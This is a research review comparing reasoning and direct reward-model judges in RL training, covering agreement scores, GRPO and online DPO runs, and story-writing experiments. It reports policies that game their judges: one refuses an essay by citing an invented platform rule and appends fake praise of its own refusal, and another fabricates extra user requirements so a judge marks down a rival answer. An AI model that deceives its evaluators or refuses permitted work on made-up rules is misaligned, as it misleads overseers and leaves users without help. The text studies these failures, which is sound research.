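A developer can change what a generative judge looks for by editing its prompt, whereas a standard scalar model's criteria come from its training data. But users can't set the criteria of judges that write their own, such as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF*. They trained reward models to decide whether a response meets one stated criterion, such as clarity, which the user can replace at any time. Explicit criteria can also lead to reward hacking. In early checklist runs, some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, until the developers added a requirement to address the request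 directly.

Generative judges often handle unfamiliar material better than scalar models. Lee and colleagues' judge scored 81.3 on RM-Bench and their scalar model scored 75.7; neither had been trained on it. On PPE's checkable questions, the scalar model led 65.8 to 64.0, mostly because the judge did poorly on precise instructions. In RLLM, policies trained only on math also improved in physics, from 15.6 to 18.8 with the trained judge and to 16.9 with Skywork, but the judge's own training had included science problems.

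The reasons a generative reward model writes can help developers find faults, even though they may not have determined its verdict. *SHE* (2025) describes a system that rates how well products match a shopper's search. It did about equally well with a scalar reward model (77.3) and a generative one (77.7), but the developers couldn't work out why the scalar model gave its scores.

Judges are also used in production. Beam's developers used one as the main reward in GRPO, and human raters preferred the finished model to GLM 5.2 in 56.3% of comparisons, but there was no run with a scalar reward model to compare it with. Their first attempt collapsed when the policy learned to exploit the judge, and they had to add a length penalty because the judge favoured long answers.

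### Which to use

A scalar model is the better choice when the developer has plenty of preference data similar to the policy's outputs, can train the reward model from the policy's own lineage, and needs many scores. It is also safer if the budget allows only one short judgment per rollout, because generative judges in these experiments lost much of their advantage when they didn't compare responses.

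A generative reward model is worth the extra compute when judging whether a response is right requires working through it, when preference data are scarce, or when the criteria differ from one prompt to the next. The model should be good at the task it judges, and it should compare rollouts with each other when quality is a matter of degree. For math with simple numerical answers, a program that checks the answer provides most of the benefit without either kind of reward model.

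## Reasoning and direct judges compared in GRPO training

The comparisons so far don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges also differ in other ways, such as size, model family or how they compare responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, designed their March 2026 study to isolate it. They trained direct and reasoning judges from one model family on one gold judge's labels, used them to train the same policies, and had the gold judge score the results. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges finished with much higher gold scores than those trained with any direct judge. When the researchers read the responses of one of these high-scoring policies, they found it was refusing to do what users asked.

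### The judges and the policies

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length about each response and then graded it from 0 to 9. It labelled the smaller judges' training data and later scored the policies, so every judge had the same target. If the labels had come from elsewhere, a judge could have done badly just because they reflected different preferences from the evaluator's. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models, so the researchers chose a gold judge from another family to avoid bias.

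The direct judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. The direct judges were fine-tuned to output the gold judge's grade immediately. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and grades, then trained further with reinforcement learning.

All the responses in this training data came from a variety of language models. The researchers left out the source data's responses from a single fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model so that the judges would generalise better.

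The researchers told the judges to prioritize precise instruction following, then helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. In preliminary runs, policies had started writing text to manipulate the judge, so the researchers marked the start and end of each response in the prompt and told the judge to treat manipulative content as a sign of very poor quality.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct were each trained as policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The 117,000 training prompts were new to the judges, and another 1,000 served as a test set. The small judge provided all the rewards during training, and the gold judge scored saved versions of each policy on the test set.

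### Agreement with the gold judge

The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical grades, disagreement is the average squared difference between two grades. If the grades have a standard deviation of 3, two grades picked at random have an average squared difference of 18. An alpha of 0.88, or 88 on the scale used here, then means the two judges' grades have an average squared difference of 0.12 × 18 = 2.2, so they are typically about 1.5 points apart. At 86, they are about 1.6 points apart.

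Before training as judges, the Qwen3 models agreed more with the gold judge when they reasoned first, except for the 1.7B model, apparently because it often skipped the reasoning. Training removed most of the gap. The 14B direct judge's score rose from 41.7 to 87.8, compared with 85.9 for the 4B reasoning judge and 89.3 for the 8B reasoning judge. On these scores, the 14B direct judge looked like at least as good a choice as the 4B reasoning judge.

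### Scores during training

Most policies trained with direct judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from those judges. Their gold scores rose at first and then dropped sharply, across all four sizes of direct judge and all three policies. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and dropped later, but they still dropped.

GRPO may have contributed, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges even tiny differences between them. When a judge gives almost every response the top score, the policy still receives full-sized updates, based on differences that may be unrelated to quality.

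A KL penalty is a common safeguard that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. The main runs did not use one, but Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B direct judge and the Llama policy, and the policy ended up reward hacking at every weight. This matches an earlier result for scalar models by Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given distance from its start but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance.

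With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies also came close to the maximum reward, but this time the gold score kept rising too. It rose slowly at first, then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. The researchers took this as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. Lee and colleagues ended their GRPO comparison after 100 steps, and Wang, Liu and colleagues ended theirs after 90. Batch sizes and other settings differ, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but runs that short may end before such a strategy appears.

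Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B) still declined in gold score. They reached a higher gold score than policies trained with the 1.7B direct judge and declined less severely.

### What a high-scoring policy wrote

In one example from step 1,100, a user asked the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy refused, citing a nonexistent platform rule against writing such text. It then added text suggesting that its response was over, followed by what looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal. After that, it wrote out the supposed rule, which prohibited exactly what the user had requested, and repeated several times that refusing was correct.

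The gold judge gave this response 9 out of 9. Its reasoning treated the invented rule as real, called the refusal appropriate and stated that the response contained no manipulative content. The researchers checked 100 of the policy's responses by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

They then tried, without success, to get the gold judge to detect this pattern. They changed the format, content and structure of its instructions, added warnings about the pattern specifically, and put rules in the system prompt, which gpt-oss-120b is trained to prioritize over the user's message.

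### A different judge and benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2 to find out whether the strategy worked only on the gold judge. This benchmark has different prompts, and its judge, GPT-4.1 in this test, compares each response with one from a baseline model. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the policy wins, after a correction for length and formatting. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions.

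| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

On creative writing, the 8B policy scored 89.6, about level with DeepSeek-R1 and ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On hard prompts it scored only 39.1, but this was nearly five times the score of Nemotron, a much larger model also derived from Llama 3.1, so the strategy probably helped there too. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on the benchmark. The researchers suspect that the starting model explains the difference, but they did not test this.

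The other Llama policy in the table came from a smaller experiment with judges that compare two responses. A rollout's reward was the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beat. The 8B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the 8B direct judge on 90.0%. Again, the policy trained with the direct judge eventually hacked the reward, while the gold score of the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept rising. Because pairwise training is much slower, the researchers tried only one policy and one size of judge.

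This policy also manipulated its judge, but in a way suited to comparisons. It answered the question, then added a false version of the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. In one case, the user wanted a Python script that takes screenshots from a video every ten seconds. The policy made it look as though the user had also asked for particular headings, a particular script and a particular last word. GPT-4.1 treated these requirements as genuine and marked down o3-mini's answer for ignoring them. The policy's script would probably not run, because it calls a screenshot function that MoviePy, the video library it uses, does not appear to have.

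With this approach, the policy nearly matched o3 on both parts of the benchmark. Without the correction for length and formatting, it won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

### Which features of the judge mattered

Liu and colleagues also varied how they built the judges that grade one response at a time. The last column shows how the policies did according to the gold judge.

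| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| Direct, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.1 | reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium length | 86.0 | better than short, below full length |
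| Reasoning, 8B, short | 79.9 | more severe reward hacking |

Three of these judges have almost the same agreement score on a fixed set of responses, about 86, so that score could not have predicted how differently the policies trained with them turned out. Policies trained with the 4B reasoning judge kept improving according to the gold judge. Those trained with the 8B judge without distillation ended up reward hacking, and those trained with the medium-length 8B judge had results in between.

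The judges without distillation learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and their grades matched the gold judge's fairly well. But policies trained with them earned high rewards from these judges and low scores from the gold judge, as with direct judges. Reasoning before the verdict was therefore not enough to prevent this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also trained reasoning judges without a gold judge's reasoning, and found that direct judges usually produced policies that wrote better stories.

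An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before grading was no substitute either. The policies soon earned higher rewards from it, but their gold scores improved very little.

The written criteria were meant to give a direct judge some of the same information. For each prompt, the gold judge wrote a list of points to check, and the direct judge saw this list both in training and while scoring the policy. The criteria raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. The trained judge gained only two points, and policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking. One possible reason is that even with a list of what to look for, a direct judge still has to decide in one step whether the response contains it.

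*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways that training on written criteria can fail. The judge may credit a response with meeting criteria that stronger judges consider unmet, or the criteria may be incomplete, so that a response satisfies them but is still worse overall. The study scores its policies with three judges from different model families, which reduces dependence on any one judge. Liu and colleagues' experiment used a single gold judge, so it cannot show which kind of failure occurred.

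The researchers varied reasoning length by setting gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort and training an 8B judge on each set of reasoning texts. The judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge reached high rewards sooner but ended up with worse gold scores. This is good evidence that longer reasoning helped, but part of the effect may come from accuracy, since agreement rose with length from 79.9 to 89.3. The short-reasoning judge was also trained on fewer examples, 125,000 compared with about 165,000 for the other two.

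### Better preferences or shared blind spots

The results have two possible explanations. The distilled reasoning judges may have reproduced the gold judge's preferences more accurately than the other judges did, or they may have reproduced its errors, so that a policy that learned to get undeserved high scores from the small judge could get them from the gold judge as well.

The first explanation fits how the judges graded unfamiliar responses. By the end of training, the policies were writing text unlike anything in the judges' training data. The direct judges gave this text close to 9, while the gold judge gave it low grades. The 4B and 8B reasoning judges still roughly matched the gold judge's grades. Training on the gold judge's reasoning improved the match, and so did using more of it, as one would expect if the reasoning shows how the gold judge reaches its grades. The 1.7B results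 also fit, because policies trained with the reasoning judge reached a higher peak and declined less than those trained with the direct judge, with no sign that they had learned to fool the gold judge.

The responses support the second explanation. A refusal based on an invented rule does not help someone who asked for an essay, yet both judges graded it highly. The policy learned this strategy by trial and error against a 4B judge. It never received a score from gpt-oss-120b during training, but the strategy also worked on that model, which is almost 30 times as large. Policies trained with direct judges and undistilled reasoning judges also found ways to earn top scores from those judges, but the gold judge did not rate their responses highly.

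The form of the deception may also be a clue. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wide range of requests using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. When such a model acts as a judge, it may often check in its reasoning whether the request was allowed, as it did with the essay. A small judge trained on many thousands of these texts could pick up the same habit, and a policy could then exploit it by supplying a rule. This is an inference, since nobody has searched the training texts for such checks or tested the effect of removing them.

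The model card also reports weaknesses that would make gpt-oss-120b easier to manipulate. In a test where user messages tried to make the model break a system prompt instruction, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-120b's reasoning can contain made-up content, because the developers did not train the reasoning directly. Consistent with this warning, Lai and colleagues found that more than a third of the model's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with reasons that did not match the reference.

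GPT-4.1 was not used to train the judges, but it was also fooled by the refusals. The weakness may therefore be common among language-model judges, and not something the small judge learned from gpt-oss-120b. However, OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share the weakness for that reason. Testing judges from several other developers would help to settle this.

The two explanations are compatible, because an accurate copy of a judge reproduces the judge's mistakes along with its good judgment. It is still unknown how much the policies improved before they began to deceive. The slow rise in gold scores over the first several hundred steps may reflect better responses, and the later jump probably reflects the deception. But the researchers collected no human ratings, ran no automatically scored tests such as IFEval, and analysed only one response in detail, from late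 in training.

They also did not train a policy directly against gpt-oss-120b. If that policy had learned the same refusals, the flaw would clearly be in the gold judge, and making the small judge a better copy would not remove it. In *RLLM*, the policy trained directly against gpt-oss-120b improved on math contests, but that is little evidence about essays, where a judge has no correct answer to work out.

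## Reasoning and direct judges compared on story writing, and why the two studies disagree

Raychev and colleagues compared reasoning and direct judges on story writing and got nearly the opposite result. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than their direct judges did at every size, but the direct judge produced the policy with the higher gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The study came out in October 2026, seven months after the one by Liu and colleagues, but Wang (2026) notes in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that the team had earlier submitted a version to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, which did not accept it.

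### From Reddit votes to trained judges

The preferences came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas, write stories for them and vote on the results. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these votes into 43,827 training pairs. Each pair has two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the more popular story was also newer and had a clear lead. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

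Raychev and colleagues made their gold judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs. They chose a direct judge to keep the cost of evaluation down. On 1,000 held-out pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. It then labelled about 21,800 further pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The direct judges learned by fine-tuning on the gold judge's verdicts. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, with a reward for each verdict that matched the gold judge's. (An extra reward for being right in both orders of presentation had no real effect, because GRPO's normalisation cancelled it.)

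The researchers chose GRPO after trying other methods on the 4B reasoning judge. Without training, this judge agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of pairs. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct judgments, an idea Mahan and colleagues had used in 2024. It raised agreement only to 60.7%. Distillation from Qwen3-32B's reasoning brought agreement to 64.7%, and GRPO brought it to 83.2%.

Lucky guesses may explain why STaR helped so little. Suppose the untrained judge could tell which story was better in 20 pairs out of 100 and guessed on the other 80. It would get about 60 right, and two thirds of the judgments that STaR kept would be lucky guesses with irrelevant reasoning.

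The weak result for distillation is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that it was essential, because their small judges copied the gold judge's own reasoning. Here the gold judge wrote none, so the reasoning had to come from another source. Fein and colleagues found a similar pattern with story judges. Judges fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's explanations agreed with the votes 72% of the time, compared with about 78% for judges trained on verdicts alone.

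### Results in eight matched settings

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step of online DPO, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared the two stories in both orders, and the trainer discarded the pair if the verdicts disagreed. The main runs lasted about 460 steps, and the researchers saved a set of the policy's stories every ten steps. The gold judge compared stories from different runs and steps, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

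An Elo difference translates into an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

On average, the policies trained with direct judges peaked 126 Elo points higher than those trained with reasoning judges of the same size. The gold judge would therefore rate the direct judge's policy higher in about 67% of comparisons between the two policies at their peaks.

| Policy | Judges | Lead of the direct judge's policy at peak (Elo) | 95% interval | Equivalent win rate |
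|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The intervals exclude zero in five of the eight settings. They reflect how much the ratings depend on which comparisons the gold judge happened to make, but not how much results would vary between training runs, because the researchers trained only one policy per judge in each setting. The same two 4B judges also appear in four of the settings, so an unusually good direct judge or a poor reasoning judge at that size would affect half the table.

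A run's highest rating is partly luck, because ratings fluctuate. In a separate comparison of trained and untrained judges, the ratings of two runs with reasoning judges changed by 128 and 76 Elo between steps 450 and 460, about as much as the average gap between reasoning and direct judges. But averaging each run's five best snapshots still leaves the direct judges ahead in seven of eight settings, by 107 Elo on average, so a single lucky snapshot does not explain the result.

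The policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, losing 130 Elo on average by the end, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. The average gap therefore grew to nearly 200 Elo, which corresponds to a win rate of about 76% for the policies trained with direct judges.

One run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge showed the usual pattern of reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions are comparable.

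### Choosing a judge checkpoint

A developer who trains a judge normally keeps the version with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues tested this practice by saving a 4B reasoning judge every 50 training steps and using the saved versions to train policies. The judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the version from step 250 produced a better policy than the one from step 300.

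Ratings vary too much for one pair of runs to show that the last 50 steps made the judge worse for training, but the runs do show that a three-point gain in the judge's accuracy did not guarantee a better policy. Training the judge still helped overall. With 4B judges and a 4B policy, it raised the policy's peak rating from 476 to 961 for the direct judge and from 542 to 803 for the reasoning judge.

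A short derivation in Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's paper explains how accuracy can mislead in DPO. For a pair of stories, Δ measures how much more strongly the policy favours the better story than the reference model does. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong verdict gives −log σ(−βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β controls how closely the policy is tied to the reference model. The gradients of the two losses differ by β∇Δ. The harm from a wrong verdict therefore depends on how that pair would change the policy, which accuracy does not measure.

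At the start of training Δ is zero, and a wrong verdict pushes the policy as hard as a right one would, but in the opposite direction. If a judge gets 80 of 100 similar pairs right, the 20 errors cancel 20 of the correct verdicts and the policy still moves the right way. But if all 20 errors concern stories with a surprise ending, no correct verdicts cancel them, and the policy learns the wrong lesson about such endings. The judges also train the policy on different selections of pairs, because the trainer discards contradictory verdicts and each judge contradicts itself on different pairs.

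A similar mismatch appeared in reinforcement learning on science questions. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.7B judge trained the best policy, according to GPT-4o's grades on 100 held-out prompts, even though an 8B judge of the same type was highly accurate on fixed examples. In eight groups of four responses from late in training, the 8B judge gave nearly the same reward to every response within a group, so GRPO had almost no signal to learn from. The 1.7B judge still distinguished between the responses. Razin and colleagues described the same problem of low reward variance for scalar models. The paper recommends choosing a judge by the quality of the policy it trains.

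In practice, a developer can keep several checkpoints of the judge, train a policy briefly with each, and compare the policies using a separate evaluator. Short runs will miss problems that appear late in training, but they test the judge on the policy's own responses.

### Judge size and policy size

Training with larger direct judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the peak gold rating rose from 1,488 with the 4B direct judge to 1,549 with the 8B one and 1,719 with the 14B one. Increasing the size of reasoning judges helped less consistently. The peak was 1,507 with the 8B reasoning judge and 1,451 with the 14B one.

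Larger policies also did better with direct judges. With the same 4B direct judge, moving from a 4B to an 8B policy raised the peak score from 1,488 to 1,736. With the 4B reasoning judge, larger policies peaked sooner. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though Raychev and colleagues did not examine what the policies had found.

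These results support different ways of dividing a fixed total of 12 billion parameters. The table shows the average of each run's five best ratings.

| Division | Direct judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B policy, 4B judge | 1,645 | 1,402 |
| 4B policy, 8B judge | 1,513 | 1,488 |

Extra parameters helped more in the policy when the judge was direct, but more in the judge when it was a reasoning judge. Each figure comes from one run, and parameter counts understate the compute a reasoning judge needs, because it writes much more text per verdict.

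The researchers also fitted a formula to all 16 runs. On average, doubling the judge's size went with a gain of 136 Elo for direct judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size went with average gains of 176 Elo with direct judges and 119 with reasoning judges. The formula fits well, but it has six coefficients for 16 data points, so it summarises these runs and is a poor basis for predicting larger ones.

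Developers may wonder whether the judge has to be bigger than the policy or simply good at judging. Wang tried to separate these possibilities on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems. He trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against untrained direct judges that did not see the correct answers. For each judge, he set an acceptance threshold that let through 80% of correct solutions at the start, and then tracked its false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that it accepted. With the 0.5B policy, the rate changed as follows:

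| Judge | At the start | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Across twelve combinations of judge and policy, the policy tended to fool a judge less if the judge had been better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training (a rank correlation of −0.69).

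The ratio of judge size to policy size predicted less about how quickly the policy learned to fool the judge. A 3B judge, about six times as large as its 0.5B policy, came to accept half of the wrong solutions it would originally have rejected after about 26 steps. A 7B judge, about five times as large as its 1.5B policy, took about 90 steps to reach the same point. If the ratio determined the speed, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long. Wang could not formally rule out an effect of the ratio with only twelve combinations, and only one of his judges was smaller than its policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a judge weaker than its policy and found that the policy exploited it quickly, and faster when the judge was weaker still.

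Bigger judges did not make these policies better at math in any combination. The accuracy of the policy's most likely answer never rose more than four points above its starting level. Rewarding the 1.5B policy for correct answers instead raised its accuracy by about five points, so at least for that policy, the judges caused the lack of improvement. The stories in Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's experiment have no answer key, and the apparent benefit of larger judges there depends on the gold judge.

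### How far the gold judge can be trusted

The gold judge agreed with 79% of Reddit votes on stories written by people, but in the experiment it rated stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues tested how well such agreement carries over to model-written stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then picked the best and worst for each prompt using a scalar reward model that agreed with 78% of the votes on human-written stories. When 46 people compared these pairs, they preferred the story the model had scored higher only 56.4% of the time. The gold judge is a different model, but it was trained on votes from the same dataset and might do no better.

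Raychev and colleagues checked their result with a second judge, Qwen3-235B, which compared 80 pairs of stories. Half the pairs came from 4B policies trained with 4B judges and half from 4B policies trained with 14B judges, with each policy at its peak. The second judge chose the story from the direct judge's policy 42 times, or 52.5%, with an error range of 42% to 63%. The gold ratings imply win rates of 69% and 82% in these two settings, or about 60 wins out of 80. The researchers call the check inconclusive about which judges are better. It does suggest that the direct judges' advantage was much smaller under the second judge than under the gold judge.

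Another reason for caution is that, at its peak, the 4B policy trained with the 4B direct judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. That would bother anyone who used the model regularly, but the gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across hundreds of them. The refusals in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study were a far worse failure, but in both studies a policy that the gold judge rated highly had learned to repeat a formula.

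The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the direct judges learned from examples of correct verdicts while the reasoning judges learned from rewards. Some of the gap may therefore come from the training method. A direct judge can also learn from rewards, using GRPO, but the experiment did not include one.

### Where the two studies differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
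|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on votes, which answers directly |
| Source of the reasoning judges' reasoning | distilled from the gold judge, then refined by GRPO | learned by GRPO from verdicts alone |
| Scoring format | grades from 0 to 9, with a smaller test on pairs | pairs |
| Task | general instructions | short stories |
| Policy training | GRPO | online DPO |
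| Length of training | up to 1,200 steps | about 460 steps |
| Judges with the best gold scores | distilled reasoning judges | usually direct judges |

The two studies disagree less than the last row suggests. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, and these led to reward hacking. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov used only this kind of reasoning judge in policy training, and their policies also tended to decline. The studies therefore roughly agree about reasoning judges that learn from verdicts or grades alone. They disagree about direct judges, which led to severe reward hacking in the first study and mostly good gold ratings in the second.

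One explanation is that a policy earns high gold scores when its judge reaches verdicts the same way the gold judge does. In the first study, the distilled judges copied the gold judge's reasoning, while the direct judges predicted the outcome of that reasoning in a single step. In the second study, the gold judge answered directly, and the small direct judges shared its model family, output format and training method. Judges this similar will probably respond to unfamiliar text in the same way, including text that a policy has learned to write because one of them overrates it.

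This explanation is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither team tested it. If it is right, neither result shows which kind of judge trains policies that people prefer. Each would mainly show that training with a judge that closely matches the evaluator produces policies that score well with that evaluator.

The second judge's verdicts don't easily fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which only output format and model family matter. Qwen3-235B also answered directly and belongs to the same family, so it should have favoured the direct judges' policies, but it was almost evenly split. The match may also need to include the fine-tuning, or the preferences that a judge falls back on when stories are unfamiliar. Raychev and colleagues raise the second possibility. On stories unlike those in its training data, a fine-tuned judge might revert to the preferences of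 the model it started from, and the gold judge and the direct judges may share those preferences. Comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in policy training would show whether this happens.

The difference in tasks could also explain the conflict. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that generative reward models do worse when their style of reasoning does not suit the task, and step-by-step analysis may suit an instruction with several requirements better than a story. But the reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges on stories written by people, so this explanation works only if reasoning becomes a disadvantage on the policy's own stories.

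Training length may also help explain the disagreement. The rapid rise in gold score under distilled reasoning judges began well after the point where the story runs stopped. The story policies had received feedback on about 177,000 stories by step 460, whereas Liu, Yu and colleagues' policies wrote at least 1.2 million responses over their full runs. With more training, the direct judges in the story experiment might have failed too, though they showed little sign of it within the runs tested. When the researchers let the policy move further from the reference model by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. One would expect this if the policy still had room to improve before it began to exploit the judge.

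The scoring format is a less likely cause, because Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller experiment with pairs. The training algorithm could still be the cause, since direct judges may be safer with online DPO than with GRPO. Online DPO discarded any pair on which the judge's verdicts contradicted each other, which removed some of the least reliable feedback, and it used only the direction of each preference, not its size. GRPO can magnify tiny differences between near-perfect grades.

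### An experiment that could settle the question

A crossed experiment would vary the gold judge and the small judges separately while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could fine-tune two gold judges, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly, from the same language model on the same story votes. Both would label the same pairs, and the researchers would use each set of labels to train a small direct judge and a small reasoning judge that learns from verdicts alone. They would also distill a fifth small judge from the text the reasoning gold judge writes. They would then train the same policy against each of the five small judges in several runs of at least 1,200 steps, and both gold judges would rate all the resulting policies.

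The explanations predict different winners:

| If the main cause is | Best judge under the direct gold judge | Best judge under the reasoning gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| similarity to the gold judge | direct | distilled reasoning |
| a general benefit of reasoning | reasoning | reasoning |
| a poor fit between reasoning and stories | direct | direct |

Training another direct judge with GRPO would separate the effect of the output format from that of the training method. Repeating some of the policy runs with GRPO instead of online DPO would show whether the results depend on the algorithm. People should also read a sample of the stories without knowing which judge was used to train the policy, because both gold judges might overrate a policy's stories. The design needs only 15 policy runs, even with three for each of the five main judges. That is about as many as the 16 in Raychev, Lile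 and Rafailov's main comparison, though each run would be longer.

By early December 2026, nobody had published a replication or a crossed version of the story experiment. Raychev and colleagues ran a side experiment on general instructions with a reasoning model as the evaluator, but the judges had no training for the task, and the paper draws no conclusion from it about the two formats. An easier first step would be to have a reasoning judge, fine-tuned on the same Reddit votes, rate the stories the team saved from its main runs. If the direct judges' lead disappeared or reversed, the lead would be due more to the choice of gold judge than to the quality of the stories.

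## Scoring responses singly or in pairs, and correcting position bias

A judge can score one response at a time (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise). Pointwise judging needs few calls but often gives several responses the same score. Pairwise judging is better at separating responses of similar quality, but the verdict can depend on which response comes first.

### Ties and call counts

If a pointwise judge gives all eight rollouts in a group a 7, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The probabilities behind those grades usually still differ, though. For one rollout, the judge might give grade 6 a probability of 10%, grade 7 a probability of 70% and grade 8 a probability of 20%. For another, the probabilities might be 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely grade is 7 both times, but the expected scores differ:

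- first rollout: 0.1 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.1
- second rollout: 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8

Liu, Yu and colleagues used the expected score as the reward, which breaks the tie without extra calls. This works less well with reasoning judges, whose probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1, so the developer has to average several judgments instead.

Pairwise judging avoids the problem by asking only which response is better. In the *RLLM* experiments on chat, policies did better when the judge compared every pair of rollouts than when it scored them one at a time. The drawback is the number of calls:

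| Scheme | Calls per group of 8 | Calls for 128 groups of 8 | Calls per group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response alone | 8 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 3,584 | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 7,168 | 240 |
| Circle (each response against the next) | 8 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Every response against one reference from the group | 7 | 896 | 15 |

A pairwise call also costs more than a pointwise one, because the judge reads two responses.

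Pairwise schemes that use fewer comparisons provide less information. If the reference is the fourth-best of eight responses, the best three all get the same reward. In a circle, each response is compared with only two others, so a mediocre response between two weak ones looks strong.

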